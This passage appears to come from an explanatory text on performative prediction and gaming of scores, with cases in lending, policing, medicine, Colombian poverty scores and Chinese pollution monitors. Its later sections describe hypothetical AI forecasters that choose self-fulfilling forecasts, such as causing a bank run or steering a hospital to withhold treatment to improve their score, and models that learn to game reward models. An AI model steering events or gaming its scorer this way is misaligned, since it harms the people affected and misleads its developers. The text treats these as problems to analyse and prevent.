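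Selection can also hide gaming. Suppose the 300 applicants do add surnames, but the officer now interviews everyone who lists them and turns away 65 of the 100 who would default. Of the 735 who get loans, 700 repay, again 95 percent. The lender may conclude that nobody is gaming its rule, even though it relies on the officer to catch the people who do.

A lender should therefore record who approved each loan and why. If it retrains without the officer's 100 loans, it will have no outcomes for people without surnames. To get representative outcomes, it would have to lend to a random sample of these people.

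### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crimes will happen next, and police departments send patrols there. Officers come across crimes only where they patrol, and the crimes they record there feed into later forecasts. Ensign and colleagues model this loop as an urn of coloured balls.

1. Put red and black balls in an urn to stand for recorded crimes in districts A and B.
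2. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the only officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back.
3. If the officer comes across a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

If crime is equally common in both districts, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the number of balls of each colour at the start determines how likely each value is. With one of each, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The department could therefore end up sending most of its patrols to either district by chance.

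If crime is even slightly more common in one district, that district eventually gets all the patrols. In Ensign and colleagues' example, an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11 percent chance in district B. A ball drawn from an urn decides which district the officer visits, and another ball for that district is added if the officer finds a crime. When the urn is evenly split, B gets 11 of every 21 new balls, or 52.4 percent. Once B holds 52.4 percent of the urn, it gets 54.8 percent of the new balls. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising towards 100 percent.

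With rates this close, however, the process is extremely slow. A's records grow roughly as the 10/11 power of B's, so an urn that starts evenly split becomes nine-tenths black only after B's records have grown about 30-billion-fold. Over any realistic period, old records and early luck would matter more than the difference in crime.

The feedback loop between patrols and crime records develops faster when crime rates differ more and old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions of Oakland, California, using estimates of daily drug use and giving each record a 1 percent chance of disappearing per round. Over 1,000 days, patrols converged on the region with more drug use, although allocating them in proportion to incidents would have sent only 56.7 percent there.

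Residents' reports don't depend on where officers go, so they weaken the loop but don't remove it. Suppose the rates are 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B, and the model gives residents' reports and officers' discoveries equal weight. A has a third of the crime, but by Ensign and colleagues' formula it ends up with only 27 percent of the patrols.

Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the department ignores 90 percent of the crimes that officers find there and 10 percent of those they find in B. Each district's expected number of new records is then 0.09 times its crime rate (0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B), so the records reflect the crime rates and not the patrols. The department could instead keep every record and divide its weight by the share of patrols that went to that district, which is a standard correction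 for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial system, by filtering its inputs without changing the software. In 300 simulated years, the unfiltered predictions swung widely and didn't settle at the right ratio, while the filtered ones fluctuated around it. But the simulations assume that officers and residents record crime in proportion to how much occurs. If officers record a larger share of the offences they see in one district than in the other, the correction preserves that bias.

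A lender can weight its records in the same way, by dividing each loan's weight by the applicant's chance of acceptance. This works only if every applicant had some chance of being accepted. A lender with a fixed threshold never lends to anyone below it, whereas the urn always leaves some chance of a patrol in each district, which is partly why the loop in policing can correct itself.

### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

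A decision based on a prediction can also change what happens to the subject, whereas selective labels leave outcomes unchanged. This happens at the hospital whose follow-up care makes correct warnings look like errors. Suppose its model flags 100 patients, each with a 40 percent risk of readmission, and the care halves that risk, so 20 return. A model retrained on these records would predict a 20 percent risk for similar patients. If the hospital gives follow-up care only to patients with a predicted risk above 30 percent, it would then stop giving them this care, and 40 in 100 would return.

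Gaming can produce the same false alarms. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that patients who know about the follow-up care might exaggerate their symptoms to get it. Because these patients are healthier than they claimed, they would also return less often than the model predicts. The hospital can't distinguish the two explanations using readmission rates among flagged patients. It needs to know how often similar patients return without the extra care.

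Retraining goes wrong here because the model isn't given data on who got help. It should predict the risk each patient would face without follow-up care, or give separate predictions with and without it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues make a similar suggestion for loans, where a high interest rate can itself cause a default. A lender could predict the risk of default at each interest rate it might charge.

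Withholding help can make a prediction come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows, and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help most.

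Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 percent of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. Without it, 58 percent and 20 percent would survive. The new policy cuts overall survival from 50 to 40 percent, yet the model now seems better at predicting who will survive. The AUC, a common measure of this, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. If the centre had instead stopped treating slow-growing tumours, 49 percent would have survived and the AUC would have been 0.59.

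A higher AUC can also be a good sign, depending on who gets treatment and what the hospital did before. The table below gives van Amsterdam and colleagues' results for a model that uses one binary feature and replaces a policy of treating everybody or nobody.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients predicted to do badly | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
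| Patients predicted to do badly | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients predicted to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients predicted to do well | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would reveal a change at the cancer centre, because the model predicts that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20 percent do. If the centre responds by retraining the model, the prediction will fall to 20 percent and match the records again. The model will then be stable, but it will still do harm because these patients still won't get radiotherapy.

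Van Amsterdam and colleagues rightly argue that a hospital should judge a model used for treatment decisions by what happens to patients when doctors use it, not by how well it predicts. They go slightly too far in saying that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it hasn't changed any outcomes. If a model led doctors to stop giving radiotherapy that made no difference to survival, it would stay calibrated and still spare patients the side effects.

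### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A large study of school dropout warnings shows that the effect of predictions on outcomes can be hard to measure. Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year the system used over 40 features to estimate every middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to help high-risk students first.

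*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 students who received a risk score in eighth grade. Nearly 97 percent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent at high risk. The labels were informative, but these rates don't show whether the labels helped anyone. If the warnings had led to perfectly effective help, high-risk students would have graduated as often as everyone else, and the labels would have looked uninformative.

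To measure the effect, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. The system labelled students high risk if their estimated chance of graduating was below about 75.5 percent, and moderate risk if it was from there up to about 81.5 percent. Students at 75.4 percent are much like students at 75.6 percent, so if their graduation rates differ, the label is the likely reason. The researchers compared students within one percentage point of each cutoff, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

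| Change of label | Students compared | Effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect or slight harm, because only a few thousand of the 215,000 students were near the cutoffs. The state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students got. If the labels had no effect, it could be because the help didn't work or because schools gave labelled students no extra help.

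The scores also understated students' chances of graduating. White students with scores of around 35 percent graduated about 80 percent of the time. Help could have raised their graduation rate, but probably not by 45 points. Unless it worked far better for them than for students near the cutoff, most of that gap must come from errors in the model. Non-white students who graduated at the same rate had scores closer to 60 percent, so a school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put white students ahead of non-white students who were equally likely to graduate.

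Perdomo and colleagues question whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all features and another on only school and district features. Of the 11 percent of students rated most at risk by the full model, 61 percent graduated, compared with 68 percent of the same-sized group picked by the simpler model. If help raised every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, both groups would gain equally. But that equal effect is an assumption, and the simpler model would miss struggling students in good districts.

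They also tried a test that doesn't rely on cutoffs, and it too was inconclusive. The test adds the score to a model that already has all the other features and checks whether predictions of who graduates improve. If they do, the score itself may have affected graduation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the test requires the deployer to store its predictions, and works best if those predictions are partly random or fall into separate categories. If the score is a smooth, fixed function of the features, analysts generally can't use the records to separate the effect of the score from that of the features.

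### Learning and steering

A deployer that knows how its model affects outcomes can divide a new model's error into two parts. Let φ be the current model and θ a possible replacement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the error of θ after deployment as

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on current data, which the deployer can reduce by learning. The term in brackets is the effect of steering, which is how much the error changes because the new model changes the data.

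In the earlier example of loans and savings, switching from the stable model to the performatively optimal one gives a first term of 0.2367 and a bracketed term of −0.0067. The gain from steering therefore outweighs the loss from the worse fit to current data.

A fall in error from steering doesn't show whether people are better off. Follow-up care cut readmission among the hospital's flagged patients from the predicted 40 percent to 20 percent. Withholding radiotherapy at the cancer centre cut survival from the predicted 40 percent to 20 percent. The squared error for the group falls from 0.24 to 0.20 in both cases, so a deployer that only minimises error has no reason to prefer helping patients to harming them.

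How much a deployer can gain from steering depends on its influence over people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this in 2022, which they call performative power:

P = largest value, over actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a person's data under current conditions, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. For example, if no change to a lender's rule could lead applicants to alter their savings by more than $40 on average, the lender's power over savings is at most $40. Under certain conditions, a firm can gain at most a constant times P by steering instead of only learning.

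Competition reduces this power. In one model, people change their features to get a service from a firm. A monopoly has the most power in this model, because people will accept any effort or expense up to the full value of the service. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any power. By this logic, a credit score that every lender uses could influence borrowers far more than any one lender's private rule.

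Performative power covers every action a firm could take, but measuring the effect of one action gives a lower bound on it. In 2024, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did this for online search with a browser extension that randomly rearranged people's search results. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, consistently moving the top result down cut its clicks by up to 66 percent.

The researchers used the experiment's 66 percent figure to estimate Google's influence over a price-comparison site, the kind of business at issue in the European Commission's Google Shopping case. They assumed that 80 percent of the site's visitors come from Google, that 70 percent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and that the effect is a fifth smaller in second place than in first. Applying the smaller effect to both places gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 percent of the site's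 traffic. Because the other numbers are assumptions, the result illustrates the method but doesn't establish how much traffic Google controls.

### AI systems that choose their own forecasts

So far, people have decided how to use a model's predictions. Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable AI system rewarded for accuracy could influence events itself, by choosing forecasts that make them easier to predict.

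Developers can reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Squared error is one such rule. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

An honest forecast makes the first term zero. The second term is smallest when the event is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. The forecaster normally can't affect the second term, but a forecast that people act on can change p.

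Suppose depositors trust an AI system that forecasts whether their bank will fail. If it forecasts a 2 percent chance, they leave their money in the bank, and the chance of failure is 2 percent. If it forecasts 99 percent, they withdraw their money, and the chance is 99 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has a lower expected squared error (0.0099, compared with 0.0196). A system that picks the forecast with the lowest expected error would therefore forecast 99 percent and almost certainly cause the bank to fail.

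When a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast may not be accurate. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed this in a 2023 paper on proper scoring rules. Suppose a bank's chance of failure is 20 percent plus a fifth of the forecast. A forecast of 25 percent would be exactly right and have an expected squared error of 0.188. A forecast of 16.7 percent has a lower expected error, 0.183, although the true chance is then 23.3 percent. For events with two possible outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to an accurate one, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. They also proved that this is impossible in general with three or more outcomes.

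The concern applies only if people act on the forecasts and something selects forecasts for how well they score after people have reacted. A system trained only on past events gets no reward for influence, because its forecasts could not have affected those events. The risk arises if the system searches for the forecast with the best expected score and can foresee how people will react. It can also arise without this search if a developer tries several versions in public and keeps the one with the best record, since that version may have scored well by influencing events.

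Asking the system for a separate forecast for each possible decision doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a patient has a 60 percent chance of survival with treatment and a 5 percent chance without it. With accurate forecasts, the system's expected squared error is 0.24 if the hospital treats her and 0.0475 if it doesn't. If the system falsely forecasts a 2 percent chance of survival with treatment, the hospital withholds treatment and the system gets the lower expected error. Her outcome can't show that the treatment forecast was false, because she was never treated.

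One possible remedy is to use two systems and score each by how much lower its error is than the other's. For each option, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast. Suppose the first system wrongly forecasts a 2 percent risk with treatment and the second correctly forecasts 60 percent. The hospital treats the patient, and the first system scores worse because its expected error is 0.576 and the second's is 0.24. Neither system gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that would help both equally. But this relies on both systems knowing the same things. If the second can't predict what treatment does, the first may again gain by steering the hospital towards the option that only it can predict well.

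A deployer could also hold back a random share of forecasts until the outcomes are known, and score the system only on those. A forecast that nobody has read can't influence what it predicts, so the system can improve its score only by predicting better. But nobody can use the held-back forecasts to make decisions.

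## Monitoring a deployed model over years

Subjects can take years to learn how to game a score. Colombia had used a national poverty score for about four years before suspicious scores began to pile up at its cutoff. To notice such a change and distinguish it from a recession or the effects of its own decisions, a deployer needs records from before anyone had a reason to respond to the score.

### What to record before launch

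A lender about to introduce a score should store the following while applicants still behave naturally:

- every feature it might use, including those the first model ignores
- the number of applicants at each score, in narrow bands around the planned threshold
- how strongly each feature predicts repayment
- a comparison measure that nobody gains by changing, such as an anonymous survey of people like its applicants
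- the results of a baseline audit, in which staff check a random sample of cases by some means other than the score
- how people fare under the current policy, because a harmful model can still be accurate, like the one at the cancer centre

After launch, the lender should add to each record the score, the model version, the threshold and the name of whoever entered the data. It should also keep a dated log of what outsiders have learned about the rule, so it can compare later changes with those dates.

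Checking the distribution of scores doesn't require outcomes, so the lender can do it every month. It can audit a sample each quarter, and check how well features predict repayment whenever a batch of loans falls due. For each check, it should decide in advance how large a change will trigger an investigation. Otherwise the lender can easily explain away each small decline.

### Colombia's poverty score

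In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get certain social benefits. The score ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100. Municipal staff interviewed families at home and entered their answers into software that the central government supplied to calculate the score. In urban areas, families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003.

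In the early years, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and many local politicians held unusually many interviews around elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Before 1998, Camacho and Conover could not distinguish any such gap from chance.

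Whoever lowered the scores had mostly changed the recorded answers, so most scores matched the answers and a check of the arithmetic would have found little wrong. In one crude case, a municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey.

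Camacho and Conover also tested several innocent explanations:

- The formula might naturally produce more scores just below 47 than just above. They counted the scores from all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there.
- A recession in 1999 might have made more families poor. But household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which nobody had a reason to falsify, also showed no jump when the researchers applied the same formula to them.
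- Municipalities might have started to interview poorer people. The mix of neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, and a change in the mix would have shifted the whole distribution instead of creating a sharp break at 47.

The evidence suggests that officials were more responsible than families for the break at 47. In the six months before a mayoral election, the break was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been close. In other periods, the closeness of the race made no difference. A deployer should therefore monitor by office and by the person who entered the data, as well as by applicant.

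Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. But they acknowledge that some of these people may have needed help, in which case not all of the money was wasted.

In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret, but in 2008 Bottia and colleagues documented manipulation by individuals under the new system.

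### What the warning signs mean

A cluster of scores on the favourable side of a threshold suggests that someone is responding to the rule. Suppose a lender accepts scores of 60 or more, and 300 applicants score 57 to 59 while 420 score 60 to 62. If scores in this range were about equally common before launch, we would expect about 360 applicants on each side, give or take 13. If the lender then announces a threshold of 65 and the cluster moves to 65, a quirk of the scoring formula can't be the cause.

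The applicants may still have responded honestly, since someone who works to improve her score also has little reason to go beyond the threshold. To tell improvement from gaming, the lender can compare repayment in the cluster with repayment at slightly higher scores. If people in the cluster repay almost as often, they have probably improved. If they repay much less often than people with those scores did before launch, many of them have probably gamed the score.

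A cluster near the cutoff also rules out comparing people just above it with people just below it, as researchers did for dropout warnings in Wisconsin, because those who moved across it on purpose may differ from those who didn't.

Another warning sign is a feature that improves while outcomes stay the same. If applicants have more phone contacts each year but repay no more often, they may be adding contacts to get loans. Or their new phones may import contacts automatically. The lender can check by comparing them with similar people who aren't applying. If applicants gained 12 contacts on average and non-applicants gained 9, only the extra 3 could be a response to the score. With a feature like savings, the lender should also wait for loans to fall due, because higher savings may take months to affect repayment.

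The link between a feature and the outcome may also weaken. In the example in which 300 applicants typed in surnames, the difference in repayment between people with and without surnames shrank from 20 percentage points to 12.5. A recession or selective labels could also shrink it. To check for a recession, the lender can look at features its model ignores. A recession should weaken many of those features' links to repayment too, whereas gaming should mainly affect the features the model rewards, especially those that are easy to change. To rule out selective labels, the lender needs repayment data from people it would normally reject.

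Finally, the score may diverge from a measure that carries no reward. In Colombia, the official scores and the household surveys had very similar distributions at first. By 2003, the official scores were much lower and had a break at 47 that didn't appear in the survey. Two measures can also diverge because they cover different people or someone reworded a question. A deployer should compare the two measures before launch, then check whether any later gap is concentrated where the reward is.

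### The data that monitoring needs

Many deployers never observe the outcome they want to predict. A welfare agency doesn't automatically find out whether the families it helps are really poor. It needs an audit sample, a set of randomly chosen cases whose true state someone checks independently of the score. A lender eventually learns who repays, but it can still use audits to catch false information before the loans fall due.

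Precision is the share of accepted cases that really qualify. To detect a fall in precision from p₁ to p₂, a deployer needs to audit about this many cases in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, which means that the test gives a false alarm one time in 20 if nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 percent, so the test catches a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 80 to 70 percent, the formula gives

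n = 7.84 · (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

With only 100 audited cases in each period, the deployer would detect a fall in precision from 80 to 70 percent 38 percent of the time. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80 to 75 percent, takes about 1,090 cases per period. If the deployer starts with a large baseline audit, it knows the original precision almost exactly and needs only about 140 cases in each later period to detect a fall from 80 to 70 percent.

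Repeated tests also make false alarms more likely. If precision never changes, a deployer that runs 20 independent tests over five years has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. It could use a stricter significance level of 0.25 percent for each test, which raises the required sample to about 550 cases per period. It could also audit a second sample after the first alarm, before it changes anything.

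Gaming near the threshold can be hard to see in overall precision. Suppose 5 percent of accepted applicants are just above the threshold, and precision among them falls from 80 to 40 percent. Overall precision then falls by only 2 points, which a sample of 290 would rarely detect. A separate random sample of about 20 cases from just above the threshold should be enough to detect the drop there, although the formula is only approximate for samples this small. Cases that staff audit because they look suspicious should stay out of both samples, or the deployer will overestimate how much gaming there is.

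A deployer can't tell from audits of accepted cases whether it wrongly rejects people. To find out, a lender has to accept some rejected applicants at random. If it rejects 10,000 applicants a year and lends to 2 percent of them, it makes 200 such loans. If 150 of these borrowers repay, the lender can estimate that 75 percent of rejected applicants would repay, give or take 6 points. If it earns $10 on each repaid loan and loses $100 on each default, it loses $3,500 overall. The lender should keep these loans small, since borrowers who can't repay may be worse off than if it had rejected them. These applicants may also have gamed their features in the hope of a loan, so the records don't show how they would behave if nothing depended on the score.

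Fybish and Susnjak describe a related method, the hold-out set, in which the deployer makes decisions about some people without using the model. A hospital could give these patients standard care whatever their predicted risk, then use their outcomes to retrain the model. Fybish and Susnjak warn that this raises serious ethical concerns. Withholding follow-up care that probably works is harder to justify than offering a small loan to someone who asked for one.

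Small random changes to the rule, like those used to estimate manipulation costs, can also help show whether people are gaming the rule or improving. But the effect on repayment can be hard to detect. If a higher weight on savings cuts the default rate from 10 to 9 percent, the lender needs about 13,500 borrowers in each group to detect the difference. It would probably see savings change much sooner, and should not conclude that people are gaming the rule just because it can't yet detect a fall in defaults.

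### Audits as a deterrent

If a fake earns a subject a gain g, and detection costs her that gain plus a fine F, an audit probability of p makes her expected profit

(1 − p)g − pF

She has no reason to fake if this is zero or less, which requires

p ≥ g / (g + F)

If the fine is four times the gain, auditing 20 percent of cases is enough to make gaming unprofitable. If there is no fine and people who get caught lose only what they gained, the deployer would have to audit everyone. A lender usually can't impose fines, but it can refuse to lend to someone for a year, and the value of those lost loans serves as the fine.

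Deterring gaming takes many more audits than measuring it. A lender that audits 290 of 10,000 accepted applicants, or 2.9 percent, would deter gaming only if the fine were more than 33 times the gain. Very large fines are risky because auditors make mistakes. If the lender audits 20 percent of 10,000 honest applicants and wrongly accuses 2 percent of those it audits, it will fine 40 of them.

The formula assumes that audits are unpredictable and always detect fakes. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes an experiment in Chile in which neither was true. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish reproduce. In 2015 the researchers worked with the national fish service to randomise inspections across 106 groups of market vendors. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and were fined $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers also sent mystery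 shoppers to try to buy hake, but never told the government which vendors sold it, so no vendor was penalised because of the shoppers' reports.

According to the formula, weekly inspections should have been enough to stop illegal sales. A vendor who earns $200 in two weeks makes at most about $20 per working day. Even if all of that came from hake, an inspection probability of 9 percent should deter her, and one visit a week gives a probability of at least 14 percent on any given day. But the inspections reduced illegal sales without ending them.

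One reason is that vendors learned to avoid the fines. Some hid the hake in coolers behind their price boards. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed that it was frozen fish caught legally in August, which made inspectors much less likely to fine them. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were doing one or the other. Relative to markets with no intervention, openly displayed hake became less common by 18 percentage points. Hake in any form became less common by only 13 points, a decline that isn't statistically significant. An agency that relied on what its inspectors could see would have overestimated its success.

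We can add evasion to the formula. If a subject can pay c to avoid detection with probability e, the audit probability that makes evasion unprofitable is

p ≥ (g − c) / [(1 − e)(g + F)]

In their simulations, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak assume that experienced vendors can avoid up to 70 percent of fines, at a cost of about a tenth of their average gain from selling. With these values and a fine of four times the gain, the audit probability needed to deter vendors rises from 20 to 60 percent. If evasion worked more than 82 percent of the time, even auditing everyone wouldn't deter them. Auditors should therefore vary what they check as well as whom.

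The other reason is that some vendors could predict the inspections. The same vendors sell in different markets on different days of the week, and inspectors visited some groups on a consistent schedule. Predictable inspections reduced the availability of hake by 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while unpredictable ones reduced it by 19. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.036). Vendors tended to keep selling in the markets where inspectors didn't come. Similarly, a lender that audits 20 percent of its applications by checking everything that arrives on Mondays will deter gaming only on Mondays.

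Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also report that more frequent inspections worked less well, because vendors learned the loopholes sooner. Two visits a week reduced availability by 7 points and one visit by 16, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.28), so it's weak evidence for auditing less often.

Reducing the gain from breaking the rule also worked. An information campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake in September reduced its availability by 13 points, and vendors who faced only the campaign didn't hide or freeze their fish. The campaign was almost as cost-effective as inspections, and the government later expanded it. A lender could reduce the gain from faking, g, by making first loans smaller.

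### Hardening the measurement

If people can falsify a feature, the deployer can try to measure it in a way they can't influence. China's central government suspected local officials of tampering with air pollution data, so it automated the monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after the switch, which cities made on different dates. Reported levels of PM10, a kind of particle pollution, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. At that rate, a true level of 100 would previously have been reported as about 74.

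The air is unlikely to have worsened in so many places on the day of the switch. The new instruments might have given higher readings than the old ones even without tampering. But Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities, which a difference in equipment alone would not easily explain. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that people had protected themselves too little because of the false readings.

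Automation didn't end the gaming, because local environmental bureaus still ran the stations. In late 2016 the central government handed about 1,500 of them to six private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, by Raymond Fisman, Yongxiang Wang and Naide Ye (discussed by Yang, 2026, under the same title), reports that local governments then awarded a disproportionate number of contracts to whichever firm ran their city's monitors. After these contracts, pollution fell in the ground monitors' readings but not in satellite measurements. The paper estimates that collusion cancelled out 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefits in the affected cities.

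Yang notes that this gap between the two measures could have an innocent explanation. If polluting activity moved from within 3 kilometres of a station to 5 or 10 kilometres away, the ground monitors would correctly show cleaner air, while the satellite data, which average over about 10 kilometres, would show no change. Local governments also had ordinary reasons to hire a firm that already worked in their city. Yang suggests using more detailed satellite data and looking for direct traces of tampering, such as missing readings, sudden drops at night and unusual malfunction reports.

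Tampering happened in some places. In 2018, people in Linfen blocked the monitors' air inlets, sprayed water on sensors and aimed fans at the sampling ports, which lowered readings by 30 to 50 percent. Authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the private firm.

Yang argues that the outsourcing reform was still useful because it made manipulation more expensive. A local bureau could previously interfere with its own equipment for free, but after the reform it had to offer real contracts to a firm. In the earlier models' terms, hardening raises the manipulation cost but keeps it finite. A lender that gets income figures from employers instead of applicants should expect some applicants to ask their employers for help. The lender should keep an independent measure for comparison, even after hardening the original one.

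### Deciding which models need attention

An organisation with dozens of models can't monitor all of them this closely. Fybish and Susnjak propose a Performative Strength vs. Impact Matrix to help it set priorities. Strength is how much a model changes the data the deployer later uses to train or test it. Impact is how serious the consequences of that change are. The deployer rates each as low, medium or high, which gives nine cells.

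The matrix distinguishes importance from influence. A hurricane forecast can save many lives, but it has little performative impact because it doesn't affect the hurricane. Fybish and Susnjak rate music recommendations as medium in strength and low in impact, and credit scoring as high in both. They then group the cells into three zones:

- For models with low strength and low or medium impact, they recommend ordinary monitoring for outside changes.
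- For models with medium or high strength and low impact, they consider automatic retraining safe.
- For any model with high impact, they put human governance first and advise against relying on automatic retraining.

This is a reasonable way to sort models quickly, and the last rule is the most useful. That rule would have put Colombia's poverty score in the group that needs human oversight, but it doesn't require anyone to count the scores around 47 or look for thousands of identical interviews.

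The ratings are also hard to apply consistently. Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, and one of their examples doesn't fit their definitions. They rate the impact of retail demand forecasts as medium because inaccurate forecasts lead to spoiled or missing stock. These losses come from ordinary errors, not from the model changing the data, so by their definition the impact should be low. Their written description of the zones also leaves out models with medium impact and medium or high strength, such as surge pricing.

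A deployer could base the strength rating on evidence by making small random changes to a rule and measuring how much the data change. Even then, the deployer couldn't use the matrix to decide what to do about a particular problem. Fybish and Susnjak rate credit scoring as high in strength because its predictions can be self-fulfilling, and they suggest designing the model around borrowers' financial health. That might prevent some defaults caused by high interest rates, but it wouldn't stop applicants from typing in surnames.

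### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what the checks find.

| What the checks find | Response | How to do it |
|---|---|---|
| People change a feature to differing degrees, but it still predicts the outcome | Reweight | Lower its weight, and don't raise it again just because a refit favours a higher one |
| Someone falsifies a feature, and a more reliable source exists | Harden | Switch to that source, and keep a separate measure that carries no reward |
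| Staff can verify individual cases, and a penalty is enforceable | Audit | Choose cases at random, and vary the timing and what auditors check |
| Many links weaken, including those of features the model ignores | Retrain | Include randomly accepted cases, and change the model gradually |
| The score does no better than a simple alternative, or its use harms people | Withdraw | Return to a fallback rule chosen before launch |
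| Features and outcomes improve together | Keep the rule | Check whether the improvement lasts |

A deployer may need several of these responses at once. In Colombia, the government could have started auditing the municipalities with the most suspicious records immediately, while a more secure way to collect answers would have taken longer to set up. Retraining would have been a poor first response, because the new model would have learned from invented answers.

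Deployers can more easily consider withdrawing a score if they have a simple alternative to compare it with. If half of all applicants qualify, a lottery would have a precision of 50 percent. A score whose precision has fallen from 80 to 55 percent is only 5 percentage points better than the lottery, which may not justify the cost of the audits and the effort qualified applicants make to get in.

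## When the systems being scored are AI models

AI developers depend on scores, as lenders do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. A reward model rates a system's answers during training, and a monitor flags behaviour that the developer doesn't want. In all three cases, the AI system is the subject being scored. For a coding model, improvement means writing better code, and gaming means getting a higher score without writing better code.

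A loan applicant hears about a rule and decides what to do, but an AI model changes because training reinforces whatever scored well, or because its developer releases one version instead of another. Both can happen even if the model has no information about the score. The response can also be fast and take little effort. In Colombia, suspicious scores took about four years to build up, but a developer can try thousands of answers on a reward model before anyone outside the company sees the system. The population of models then changes as a new generation, trained partly on text about earlier tests, replaces the old one.

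A developer whose model is ranked on a public leaderboard gains from a high score, as a loan applicant does. When the developer trains a model using its own reward model, it is in the lender's position, because it is worse off if a high score doesn't mean good work. Training can still lead the model to game the reward model, even though the developer never wanted that.

### Publishing the best of many variants

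Developers usually finish with several versions of a new model. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions and publishes only the highest score. If each score contains an independent, normally distributed error, the published score will on average be too high by 2 standard deviations of that error. With 10 versions it will be 1.5 too high, and with two versions 0.6. This is a regressional Goodhart failure, because no model has changed its behaviour.

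Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sources of data on the site's votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Developers could publish the score of the variant they released and keep the other scores private.

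The Arena converts votes into scores with a formula like the one for chess ratings. If model A has a score of R_A and model B a score of R_B, the chance that A wins a vote is

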